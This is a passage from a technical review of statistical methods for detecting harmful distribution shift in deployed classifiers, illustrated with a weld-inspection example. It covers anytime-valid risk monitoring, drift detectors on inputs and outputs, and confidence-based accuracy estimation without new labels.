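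Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds of this kind to test for harmful shifts, in a method that later papers call supervised risk monitoring. It needs a loss between fixed limits, such as 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error, but makes no assumption about which part of the distribution changes. The engineers first choose a tolerance ε, the increase in risk they are willing to accept, and a total false-alarm rate δ, which they split into δ_S and δ_T. From labelled data collected before deployment, they calculate an upper bound U on the approved risk, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ_S. After deployment, they update an anytime-valid lower bound Lₜ on the current risk, which holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ_T. They raise an alarm as soon as

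Lₜ > U + ε

If the current risk is at most the approved risk plus ε, an alarm can occur only if U is too low or Lₜ is too high at some time. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most δ_S + δ_T = δ, which proves the false-alarm guarantee.

If the process keeps drifting, there is no single current risk to bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas then use the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses from deployment until now:

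R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t

The betting bound assumes a constant risk, so an empirical-Bernstein bound replaces it. This type of confidence sequence adapts to the variance of the losses and allows their average to change.

The choice of bound matters a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose the weld plant approved its classifier after ten errors on 1,000 labelled welds. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest formula for U, which adds √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. With δ_S = 2.5%, that adds 4.3 percentage points, so U is 5.3%. A tolerance of two points then puts the alarm line at 7.3%, far above the plant's 3% limit. An exact binomial bound gives a U of 1.8% and an alarm line of 3.8%. The plant could also skip U and use a fixed alarm line such as 3%, which Podkopaev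 and Ramdas allow.

### What the experiments found

Podkopaev and Ramdas first simulated label shift between two overlapping classes. They treated a five-point fall in accuracy as harmful, used 1,000 labelled examples for U, and fed in up to 2,000 new examples in batches of 50. Bounds that adapt to the variance detected more of the harmful shifts, and sooner, than the simple formula did. In a second simulation, the share of one class rose by ten points after every 200 examples, and the test for running risk consistently detected the harm.

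They then trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Clean images produced no sign of harm. The only consistently harmful distortion was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the researchers monitored how often the set omitted the right one. They added three levels of fog, and only the thickest consistently led to an alarm.

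These results show that the method can distinguish harmful from harmless changes in the inputs. A comparison test that looks for any departure from identically distributed data behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless. But the experiments used abundant labels and artificial changes, and error rates were much higher than in weld inspection, so they are of little help in estimating how long a plant with 50 labels a day would take to detect a rise in errors.

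### The long memory of a running average

The running risk responds slowly to changes that come late. Suppose the weld classifier has an error rate of 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 3%. After d more days, the running risk is

(100 × 1% + d × 3%)/(100 + d)

which reaches 2% only when d = 100. If the jump comes after a year, the same rise takes another year. This is the delay even with a label for every weld, and uncertainty in the lower bound adds to it. With a fixed alarm line at 3%, the running risk would never get there.

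Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead, so a violation at any time counts. Their definition of harm no longer uses the average, but their evidence still depends on it. Their analysis of the betting test gives a longer delay when a shift comes later, because the test must first overcome the evidence from before the shift. In the version they recommend, the size of each bet depends on the average loss so far and is zero while that average is below the limit. If the weld classifier's error rate jumped to 6% after 100 days, the average would take another 67 days to pass 3%, and the betting would start only then.

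Their remedy is a sliding window that keeps only recent results. A short window drops results from the good period sooner, but it contains fewer labels and is more affected by chance. They tested the method on data from a naval gas turbine whose compressor slowly deteriorates. A model trained on data from the healthy compressor became less accurate as wear increased, and they monitored how often the true value fell outside the predicted range. With a window of 50 observations, their test had the shortest detection delays of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A plain running average of the observed losses gave some false alarms. The true values were available immediately at every step, which is rare for a working machine.

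Another remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and raise an alarm when any of them does. A test that starts just after a shift isn't slowed by data from the good period before it. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a single test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a series of restarted tests will almost certainly raise one eventually. If a new test starts at every observation, the series instead guarantees an average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm, of at least 1/δ. With δ = 5%, that minimum is only 20 welds, or less than half a day's labels, so the plant would need a much smaller δ.

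CUSUM charts achieve nearly the same effect without storing many tests. Shin and colleagues extend both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts charts to data whose exact distribution is unknown. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart replaces max(Mₙ₋₁, 1) in the CUSUM formula with Mₙ₋₁ + 1, as if the engineers added a new stake of 1 before each label. With either chart, an alarm threshold of A guarantees an average run length of at least A. Shin and colleagues apply the method to eight seasons of a basketball team's results, where it detected an improvement after LeBron James returned.

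To average at most one false alarm a year, the weld plant would need a threshold of 50 × 365 = 18,250. At an error rate of 3%, the logarithm of the CUSUM score grows by about 0.013 per label, so the score reaches that threshold after roughly 750 labels, or 15 days. This is three times as long as the single test needed, but the plant can now check every day indefinitely. The guarantee is conservative, so simulations with the plant's own error rate would probably justify a lower threshold.

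A long average run length can hide early false alarms. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an extreme example: a rule that usually raises an alarm at once can still have a long average run length if it occasionally waits a very long time. An operator who would stop production after an alarm may prefer to limit the probability of a false alarm within, say, the first month.

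### Prove harm, or prove safety?

All these guarantees limit false alarms, but not the probability that a harmful shift goes undetected for a month. A monitor that never receives a label meets them, because it never raises an alarm. Timans and colleagues prove that their test will eventually detect a risk that stays above the limit, but this could take a long time. An operator therefore can't conclude from the absence of an alarm that the model is safe.

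The reason is the choice of null hypothesis, the claim that a test treats as true until the data contradict it. In the methods above, the null hypothesis is that the risk is acceptable, so the model keeps running until the labels show that the risk is too high. An operator can instead assume that the risk is too high and run the model only while the labels show that it is acceptable.

The label cost of each approach depends on how far the true error rate r is from the limit τ. Cao proves that showing r to be above τ takes, to a first approximation, at least ln A/kl(r, τ) observations even when every item has a label. A sets how strict the control of false alarms is, and kl measures how easily data can tell the two rates apart:

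kl(r, τ) = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

The limit is 3% and the overall probability of a false conclusion is 5%, so ln A is ln 20, or about 3. The same ratio applies to showing that r is below τ. The table gives the approximate number of labels for the weld plant when the bets suit the true error rate.

| True error rate | What the labels can prove | Labels needed | Days at 50 a day |
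|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 3% | 100 | 2 |
| 1% | below 3% | 330 | 7 |
| 2% | below 3% | 1,540 | 31 |
| 3% | neither | no number suffices | – |
| 4% | above 3% | 1,920 | 38 |
| 5% | above 3% | 520 | 10 |
| 6% | above 3% | 250 | 5 |

If the error rate rises to 4%, a plant that waits for proof of harm will run a harmful model for more than a month. Requiring proof of safety instead will keep an acceptable model out of use for about as long if the rate is 2%. The 236 labels calculated at the start are consistent with the table because they are for testing only whether the error rate is above 1%. The same formula gives 332 labels for an ordinary single test of the reverse claim, that the rate is below 3%, when it is really 1%.

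These figures are optimistic, because the engineers don't know the true error rate when they choose their bets. Usama and Qadir calculate that certifying a rate below 2% takes at least 149 samples, even if none shows an unwanted change. Their general-purpose confidence sequence needs 451. A test designed for a single limit chosen in advance comes much closer to the minimum.

Timans and colleagues warn that a proof of safety holds for future data only if the process stays the same. A monitor for a changing plant must therefore keep renewing the proof with recent labels. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Drift2Act. It labels a random sample from a recent window and calculates an anytime-valid upper bound on the model's average loss in that window. While the bound is below the limit, the model keeps running and the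 system makes only corrections that need few resources. When the bound exceeds the limit, the system stops issuing unverified predictions, hands cases over, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

The tests of Drift2Act used tissue images from different hospitals, pictures in different artistic styles and artificially altered photographs, with delayed labels and a risk limit of 20%. Drift2Act violated the limit 0, 1 and 0 times on the three benchmarks, while a system that only raised alarms did so 46, 63 and 52 times, but nobody acted on those alarms. A fairer comparison is with the same controller without the upper bound, which violated the limit 7, 11 and 8 times. Adding the bound raised total costs by a quarter to a third.

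With the weld plant's 3% limit, a rule like this would often stop a good classifier. If the engineers use a seven-day window of 350 labels, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the error rate stays below 3% only when the window contains at most five errors. A classifier with a 1% error rate would have more than five errors in its window on about 14% of days, and it would fail more often with an anytime-valid bound, which is wider. But the plant would react quickly to a large shift. If the error rate jumped to 6%, the upper bound would typically rise above 3% after about one day of new labels, whereas showing that the error rate itself was above 3% would take about five days. The bound doesn't cover the last three days' welds.

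Whether to require proof of safety or wait for proof of harm depends on the fallback. If the plant can send welds to a slower ultrasonic test for a few days, requiring proof of safety may be practical. If the only alternative is to stop the line, engineers will probably wait for proof of harm, and they should then accept that moderate increases in errors can go unnoticed for weeks.

Some plants could also label more once they suspect a problem. Cao considers a monitor that labels a small share b of items in normal operation but may label every item after a warning sign. If past labels alone determine when it labels, its worst-case delay is at least about ln A/kl(r, τ) + 1/b items. The 1/b term is the wait for the next routine label. At the weld plant, b is 0.5%, so this wait is 200 welds, or half an hour of production. The three-day latency adds much more delay, because the engineers would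 wait three days for the first suspicious result and another three for the extra labels.

Cao also shows that using changes in the inputs to trigger the extra labelling can remove the 1/b wait. This can't help when the inputs stay the same, as with the cracked steel, and it can waste labels when they change harmlessly. In Cao's experiments with US census data, the inputs of an income model trained on California shifted by similar amounts in South Dakota and Washington, DC, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC. After harmless shifts, the input trigger led to requests for almost every label.

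## What do tests on inputs and model outputs detect?

Tests on inputs and model outputs detect changes in P(X), the distribution of the inputs. They need no labels, so the weld plant could run them on all 10,000 welds a day. None of them would detect the cracked steel, which changes only P(Y|X). The tests differ in which changes in P(X) they can detect, how much computation they need, and how often they raise an alarm when the model's accuracy has not fallen.

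Most tests on inputs and model outputs follow the same steps, which Hinder and colleagues set out in their survey of drift in unlabelled data. A detector summarises a window of reference data and a window of recent data, calculates the distance between the two summaries, and converts it to a common scale. This is often a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if nothing has changed. The reference window can stay fixed, for example at the month when the plant approved the model, or slide behind the recent data. A sliding window adapts to planned changes but can miss slow electrode wear, because the reference data show almost the same wear as the recent data. A fixed window makes the wear visible, but it also picks up every harmless change since approval.

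### One sensor at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of readings from one sensor. For each value x, it calculates the share of readings below x in the old data, F_old(x), and in the new data, F_new(x). The distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With n readings in each window, a gap above about 1.36√(2/n) is significant at the 5% level. If each window holds an hour's production of 400 welds, this threshold is almost ten percentage points. The test responds to changes in the average, spread or shape of a sensor's readings, and it takes little more computation than sorting them.

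The population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, divides the readings into bins. If pᵢ is the share of old readings in bin i and qᵢ the share of new ones, the index is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose the weld plant uses two bins, for readings typical of thin and thick sheets, and the share of thick sheets rises from 10% to 50%. The index is 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.1) − 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.64 + 0.24 = 0.88. In the earlier example, the same change raised the error rate to 3%. But the index is already above 0.25, at 0.27, when thick sheets make up 30% of production and the error rate is an acceptable 2%. The index would be just as high if the classifier made no more errors on thick sheets than on thin ones.

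The index takes very little computation, but its usual thresholds are not adjusted for sample size. With ten bins and only 50 new readings, it averages roughly 0.18 by chance when nothing has changed.

Control charts can monitor a sensor instead of the error rate. A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind, raises an alarm when the average of a small group of readings is more than three standard deviations from its usual level. It is good at detecting large, sudden changes in the average.

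All three methods can miss a change in how sensors relate to each other. If two thermometers in a furnace normally rise and fall together, a high reading on one with a low reading on the other is a sign of trouble, even if each reading is normal by itself.

### Several sensors together

Hotelling's T² chart extends the control chart to several sensors:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current set of readings, μ is their usual average, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the sensors vary together. If the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.9 and both read two standard deviations above average, T² is 4.2. If one reads two standard deviations above average and the other two below, T² is 80. An alarm limit as strict as three standard deviations on a single sensor would be about 12. The chart needs little computing, but it works best when readings are roughly normally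 distributed.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, makes fewer assumptions. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two sets of readings are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, new readings resemble old ones as much as old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. With this kernel, MMD can in principle detect any change in P(X), including one in correlations alone, given enough data. The kernel's width σ affects how much data is needed.

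MMD requires a lot of computation because it compares every pair of readings, and two windows of 5,000 contain about 50 million pairs. A permutation test then shuffles the readings between the windows, often thousands of times, to find how large the distance could be by chance. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by splitting the data into batches. The method measures the distance from each batch of training data to a reference batch and to a recent batch, then uses a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average. In the paper's simulations, MMD missed more changes when the batches were small. The t-test also assumes that the batches are independent, which may not hold for sensor readings.

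Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old data from new. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) labels the reference data 0 and the recent data 1, trains a simple classifier on them, and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC is high. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random new item above a random old one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The method can detect only differences that the chosen classifier can learn, and the classifier needs regular retraining.

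Hinder and colleagues compared these methods on artificial streams of 750 items, with 500 runs per setting. In two of their three datasets, only the correlation between two inputs changed. On these two, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each input did about as well as guessing, and so did D3 with logistic regression, which can separate data only along a straight boundary. D3 with a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, did very well on one of them but poorly on the other. Adding inputs that contained only noise made MMD and D3 less able to detect the change. It caused a different problem for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, by raising the chance that at least one input would appear to have changed.

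### Distances inside a neural network

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The compressed version is a point in the latent space. One kind of detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction gets worse, and another when new points lie far from old ones.

Luys and Verbeke (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*, built LSDD, a detector of the second kind, for small computers attached to machines. They train an autoencoder to place different classes in separate clusters, and store each cluster's centre and variance. The model predicts a class for each new item, and LSDD flags the item if it is too far from that class's centre. Otherwise, LSDD updates the centre and flags the item if the centre has moved too far from its old position. LSDD raises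 an alarm when the share of recent items it has flagged exceeds a threshold.

One experiment compared the drift detectors LSDD and D3 on a motor, using vibration data to identify whether its bearing was sound, damaged or misaligned. The drift was a switch in the motor's speed between 10 and 30 revolutions per second. LSDD detected all three switches, after an average of 2.7 samples, while D3 missed one and took an average of 8.5 samples. Neither raised a false alarm. LSDD used an average of 224 kilobytes of memory and ran 23 times as fast as D3.

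The test favoured the detectors. Luys and Verbeke chose the settings of both detectors on the same data and shuffled the readings within each speed, which removed their correlation in time. With these settings, one flagged item among the last ten, or two among the last 13, triggered an alarm. Luys and Verbeke didn't report how much the change of speed reduced the classifier's accuracy, and in many plants such a change is an ordinary part of production.

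LSDD can detect changes in correlations as long as the encoder preserves them when it compresses the data. Otherwise, the changes don't move the points in the latent space.

### Signals from the model

Many changes in the inputs don't affect the model's predictions, so some detectors monitor its outputs instead. The simplest apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the predicted probabilities, which takes almost no compute.

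Uncertainty drift detection, or UDD, which Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, monitors how unsure a neural network is. It uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Engineers normally do this only during training, but UDD also does it during use, so repeated passes with the same input give different answers. UDD averages the predicted probabilities p and calculates their entropy:

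H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy is 0.14 if the average prediction for a weld is 98% sound and 2% defective, and 0.97 if the split is 60% to 40%. For numerical predictions, UDD uses the variance of the answers. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method described earlier, then raises an alarm when the average uncertainty changes. Baier and colleagues used 50 passes for each classification and 100 for each numerical prediction. This much computation would be practical for a small model of weld readings but perhaps not for a large model that inspects photographs.

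UDD can detect a shift towards inputs that the model is uncertain about. In most of the datasets that Baier and colleagues tested, predictions with higher uncertainty had larger errors. But *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) points out that a model can remain confident in wrong predictions after drift, which triggers no alarm. Its confidence can also fall without any concept drift.

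*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. The student learns from the original training inputs, with the teacher's predictions in place of the true outcomes. During use, a standard detector monitors how often the two disagree, which requires one extra prediction per item. Because the student has learned to imitate the teacher only on familiar inputs, the two should disagree more on unfamiliar ones. STUDD can miss a shift towards inputs on which both models make the same mistake.

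In telecoms, *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) also uses the model's predictions as substitute labels. One of its two detectors trains a helper model on old labelled data, then trains it further on new data labelled with the deployed model's most confident predictions. It raises an alarm if the two sets of training scores differ greatly. Across two tasks, the detectors achieved F1 scores of 0.80 to 1.00. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of drifts detected. The drift came mainly from new classes, such as new locations, whose signals looked different from the old ones. If the deployed model is confidently wrong about data that looks familiar, the substitute labels will be wrong too.

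### Why plants get so many alarms

Testing more sensors produces more false alarms. A Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks if the data are normally distributed. If the weld plant charts 50 sensors every hour, it makes 1,200 checks a day and gets about three false alarms. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To average one false alarm a month, the plant would have to widen its limits to about 4.2 standard deviations. It would then need about 70 hours, instead of six, to detect a shift of two standard deviations in one of the charted averages.

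Sensors often respond to the same disturbance, so one warm afternoon can set off a dozen alarms. A T² chart turns these into one alarm, but it can hide a fault in a single sensor. With 50 uncorrelated sensors, T² averages 50 and has a standard deviation of 10. A shift of three standard deviations in one sensor's level raises T² by only about 9.

Successive readings are also correlated. A furnace changes temperature slowly, so readings a minute apart are almost the same. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, 10,000 readings estimate the average about as precisely as 530 independent ones. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate that compares two averages as if the readings were independent will give a false alarm about 65% of the time.

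When successive readings are correlated, engineers can keep only widely spaced ones, which leaves much less data, or they can predict each reading from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. But the predictions soon adjust to a lasting shift. With a correlation of 0.9, the first prediction error includes all of a one-standard-deviation jump, yet it typically stays within the chart's three-standard-deviation limit. Each later error includes only a tenth of the jump.

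Detectors that test overlapping windows use the same data repeatedly, which also produces false alarms. ShapeDD reduces the number of tests. It calculates the MMD between two adjacent windows as they move along the stream. A sudden change makes this distance rise and fall in a characteristic shape, and ShapeDD runs the full test only where it finds that shape. Gradual changes, or several changes close together, may not produce the shape, so ShapeDD can miss them.

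Seasons and planned changes of operating mode alter the inputs without necessarily making the model worse. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) used an artificial stream whose inputs repeated every 500 steps. Detectors that raised alarms at regular intervals or performed badly on this stream often had windows of 100 or 250 items, too short to contain a full cycle. A longer window helps but slows detection, and a window covering a whole year would be too slow to be useful for detecting a worn electrode. Keeping separate reference data for each product and speed avoids this delay, but each reference set is smaller and a new product has none.

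Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant, as in the supply-chain models that Eck and colleagues studied. With 10,000 welds in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap of only 1.9 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, which a shift in the average of one-twentieth of a standard deviation can produce. Engineers can also require a minimum distance, but they may then miss local faults. If a fault in one of a plant's 20 welding machines moves all its readings into the top tenth of the plant's usual readings, the population stability index, calculated with ten equal bins, rises to only 0.019, far below the usual threshold of 0.1.

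### How often does an alarm mean lower accuracy?

These tests are hard to evaluate on real datasets, which rarely record when drift began, but researchers know when it begins in artificial data. Baier and colleagues created an artificial stream in which P(Y|X) and the inputs changed together three times, and the inputs alone changed twice. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised 20 alarms, of which only three were for the changes in P(Y|X). UDD raised three alarms, all correct. On a second artificial dataset, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests raised 11 false alarms and UDD raised none. UDD took longer to detect a change, averaging 133 items on the first dataset and 247 on the second, compared with 66 and 50 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

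Results on real data are less clear. Lukats and colleagues tested seven input-only detectors on 11 real data streams, but only one of the streams had known change dates with stable periods between them. That stream contains 52,848 sensor recordings of flying insects, with five sudden temperature changes. The table gives each detector's results with the settings that best balanced missed changes, delay and false alarms.

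| Detector | What it uses | Changes missed | Average delay (items) | Average gap between false alarms (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | classifier | 60% | 92 | 20,664 |
| SPLL | likelihood under a model of the old data | 20% | 133 | 5,185 |
| BNDM | statistical test on the two windows | 0% | 146 | 4,927 |
| OCDD | share of outliers | 20% | 340 | 3,348 |
| IBDD | difference between windows treated as images | 40% | 211 | 2,451 |
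| CSDDM | clusters | 0% | 220 | 2,328 |
| UDetect | control chart | 20% | 248 | 1,446 |

If the false alarms were evenly spread, BNDM raised about 11 false alarms and five correct ones, so roughly one alarm in three was correct, compared with about one in ten for UDetect. These estimates are generous, because the researchers needed the true dates to identify the best settings. At the weld plant's rate of 10,000 items a day, BNDM would raise a false alarm about every 12 hours.

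The temperature changes probably did reduce accuracy. On the same stream, Baier and colleagues measured a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.452 for a model they never retrained and 0.516 for one they retrained after UDD's alarms. A coefficient of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

When the dates of drift in a stream are unknown, researchers often evaluate detectors by retraining a model after each alarm and measuring its accuracy. Lukats and colleagues show that this favours detectors that raise more alarms, up to a point, because frequent retraining can help even when the alarms are wrong. On the insect stream, the seven detectors' best accuracies were all between 65.4% and 66.6%, so accuracy hardly distinguished them.

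Baier and colleagues allowed for this by giving each method the same number of retrainings. Retraining on UDD's alarm dates gave better results than retraining on evenly spaced dates on all ten real datasets, although the difference was sometimes small. Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms did worse than even spacing on eight of the ten, even though the researchers kept only the most significant alarms. On data from ageing gas sensors, the coefficient was 0.484 with UDD, 0.469 with even spacing and 0.325 with Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarms.

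In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) introduced changes at known times into seven real datasets. They ranked 14 detectors, most of which use labels, over 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the researchers suddenly rearranged the input columns. Its average rank was 13.1 when they swapped class labels without changing the inputs. It was 12.7 when they removed all items with above-median values of one input, although that does change the input distribution, P(X). STUDD's average ranks for these three changes were 6.8, 9.6 and 6.4.

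STUDD's result for swapped labels may overstate how well it works with a static model. In this benchmark, the classifier kept learning from the true labels, so its predictions could change after the swap. The researchers also shuffled each dataset, which removed the correlations over time that cause many false alarms in plants.

In the earlier STUDD experiments, Cerqueira and colleagues retrained a model after each alarm on 19 real data streams. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs raised alarms so often that retraining required labels for more than 90% of the data on 13 of the streams. STUDD required far fewer labels but missed a serious loss of accuracy on bicycle-rental data. The model's kappa, a score on which 0 is no better than chance, was 0.02 on that data with STUDD and 0.31 with a detector that had access to every label. On the gas-sensor data, retraining after STUDD's alarms gave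 a kappa of 0.32, lower than the 0.38 of a model that was never retrained.

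## Can a model's accuracy be estimated without new labels?

Engineers can estimate a model's accuracy without new labels, but only by assuming that something they learned from old labelled data still holds, such as the model's calibration or the share of sound welds it wrongly rejects. When the assumption holds, the estimate is more useful than an alarm from an input test, because it gives the number of wrong predictions, not just a sign that the data have changed. But the estimate can look normal while errors increase if the assumption is wrong. Any method that uses only the inputs and the model's outputs will miss the cracked steel, for the reason proved earlier.

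### Averaging the model's confidence

A calibrated model's average confidence estimates its accuracy. If such a model makes 50 predictions with 98% confidence and 50 with 80% confidence, it should get about 49 + 40 = 89 of the 100 right. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the confidence is calibrated on the current data. Calibration means that predictions made with confidence s are correct with probability s, so the average of s over all predictions equals the expected accuracy.

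The same reasoning gives separate estimates for missed defects and false rejections. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) sets out the calculation, called confidence-based performance estimation. If s is the calibrated probability that a weld is defective, then

caught defects = sum of s over rejected welds

false rejections = sum of (1 − s) over rejected welds

missed defects = sum of s over passed welds

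The weld classifier rejects 200 of 10,000 welds a day. If the average predicted probability of a defect, s, is 75% for the rejected welds, about 150 of them are defective and 50 are sound. If the average s of the 9,800 passed welds is 0.51%, about 50 of them are defective. The 50 sound welds rejected and 50 defective welds passed make 100 errors in 10,000, so the estimated error rate is 1%, which is correct.

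Kivimäki and colleagues also calculate how far the true figure could differ from the estimate by chance. They treat each prediction as a coin toss that succeeds with a probability equal to its confidence. For a day's welds, this gives a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% for the error rate. They tested the method on simulated data whose accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8% while the confidence stayed calibrated. The estimates were right on average, even with windows of only 100 predictions, and the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. But the intervals allow only for chance, so with the cracked steel, the engineers would still see 0.8% to 1.2% when the true error rate was 3%.

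Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a variant that compares each prediction's confidence with a threshold instead of treating it as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose the threshold on old labelled data so that the share of predictions below it equals the known error rate. The share of new predictions below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. If 1% of the weld predictions used to fall below a threshold of 70% confidence and 3% do now, the estimated error rate is 3%. ATC fails when the share of low-confidence predictions no longer matches the share of wrong ones.

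In tests by Garg and colleagues, mostly on images, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But in a simulation by Kivimäki and colleagues, ATC underestimated accuracy more and more as the data shifted, even though the model's confidence was still calibrated. They also note that earlier tests of such methods used thousands of items at a time, whereas a monitor often has to estimate accuracy from a few hundred.

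### Does calibration survive the drift?

The main objection to these methods is that drift often damages calibration and accuracy together. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a paper on fraud detection, calls this a "fundamental circularity". When P(Y|X) changes, the model's confidence scores usually stay as high as before, so the accuracy estimate is too high just when an operator most needs it to be right.

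Even pure covariate shift can have this effect. In the earlier example, a move to thicker sheets raised the weld classifier's error rate from 1% to 3%. Suppose the classifier assigns 99% confidence to every weld. It was calibrated before the change, but afterwards its average confidence is still 99% while its accuracy is 97%.

Recalibration can correct this without new labels. The usual method, importance weighting, weights each old labelled weld by its type's current share of production divided by its old share. Thick-sheet welds went from 10% to 50% of production, so each counts five times. Thin-sheet welds went from 90% to 50%, so each counts 0.56 times. The weighted error rate is 3%, so the engineers can lower the reported confidence to 97%. As described earlier for covariate shift, this method assumes overlap and an unchanged P(Y|X).

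Recalibrating without the weights can make a model's calibration worse. In a simulation in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), a model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. Recalibration that ignored the covariate shift increased the gap to 4.7 points, while weighted recalibration reduced it to 1.7. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies the weights to temperature scaling, which divides a neural network's raw scores by a constant to make its confidence more or less extreme. The results were close to those of recalibration with labels from the new data.

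*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that weighting is still the mainstream remedy and that existing methods mostly calibrate only the confidence in the model's top prediction. That is enough when the model only has to choose between sound and defective, but not when an inspector needs the probability of each of several defect types.

Weights can't help with inputs that hardly appear in the old data. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, proposes counting every input far from the training data as an error and using the model's confidence to estimate accuracy only on the rest. This rule is cautious when only a few parts are unusual, but it would be far too pessimistic for the harmless change of sheet coating described earlier.

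None of these repairs works for concept drift, because the old labels reflect the old P(Y|X) however engineers weight them. The circularity objection is therefore decisive for concept drift but not for covariate shift. Label shift also upsets calibration, but engineers can repair that once they know the new defect rate.

### Working backwards from the share of flagged welds

Under pure label shift, engineers can calculate how common each outcome is from how often the classifier predicts it. Lipton, Wang and Smola described a correction of this kind in 2018 for classifiers whose inner workings are unknown. It uses the confusion matrix C, which records how often the classifier gives each output for each true outcome. If p lists the current shares of the outcomes and q the shares of the outputs, then

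q = Cp, so p = C⁻¹q

Suppose the weld plant replaces its classifier with a more sensitive one, which flags 90% of defective welds and 1% of sound ones. With two outcomes, the matrix reduces to the equation used earlier, with new rates for the share p of defective welds and the share q of flagged ones:

q = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (q − 0.01)/0.89

When 2% of welds are defective, the classifier flags 2.78% of them. If that share rises to 4.56%, the formula gives p = 4%, so the defect rate has doubled, but the error rate has barely changed.

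But the share of defects could also have stayed at 2% while, for example, a worn electrode made sound welds look defective. The classifier would flag 4.56% of all welds if it flagged about 2.8% of the sound ones instead of 1%.

| | Before | If defects double | If false flags rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective welds | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Sound welds that the classifier flags | 1% | 1% | 2.8% |
| All welds that the classifier flags | 2.78% | 4.56% | 4.56% |
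| Error rate | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Flagged welds that are defective | 65% | 79% | 39% |

The share of flagged welds is the same whether defects have doubled or false flags have risen. In the first case, the plant has a production problem and the classifier is working. In the second, production is fine and the classifier is close to the harmful level. Checking whether the new readings are still a mixture of the old ones, as described earlier, might show which has happened, but cutting open a few dozen flagged welds would be more reliable.

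The correction also depends on how well the engineers know the confusion matrix. If they measured the false-flag rate as ten in 1,000 sound welds, the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so the estimated share of defects would range from 3.1% to 4.6%. The divisor, 0.89, is the difference between the two flag rates. A classifier that separates sound and defective welds poorly has a smaller divisor, which magnifies every error in q. Similarly, if a model often confuses two types of defect, the method can't reliably estimate how common each one is.

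If the assumption holds, the engineers can also correct the classifier's predicted probabilities. A rise in the defect rate from 2% to 4% multiplies each weld's odds of being defective by (0.04/0.96)/(0.02/0.98), or about 2.

### Training a second model to predict errors

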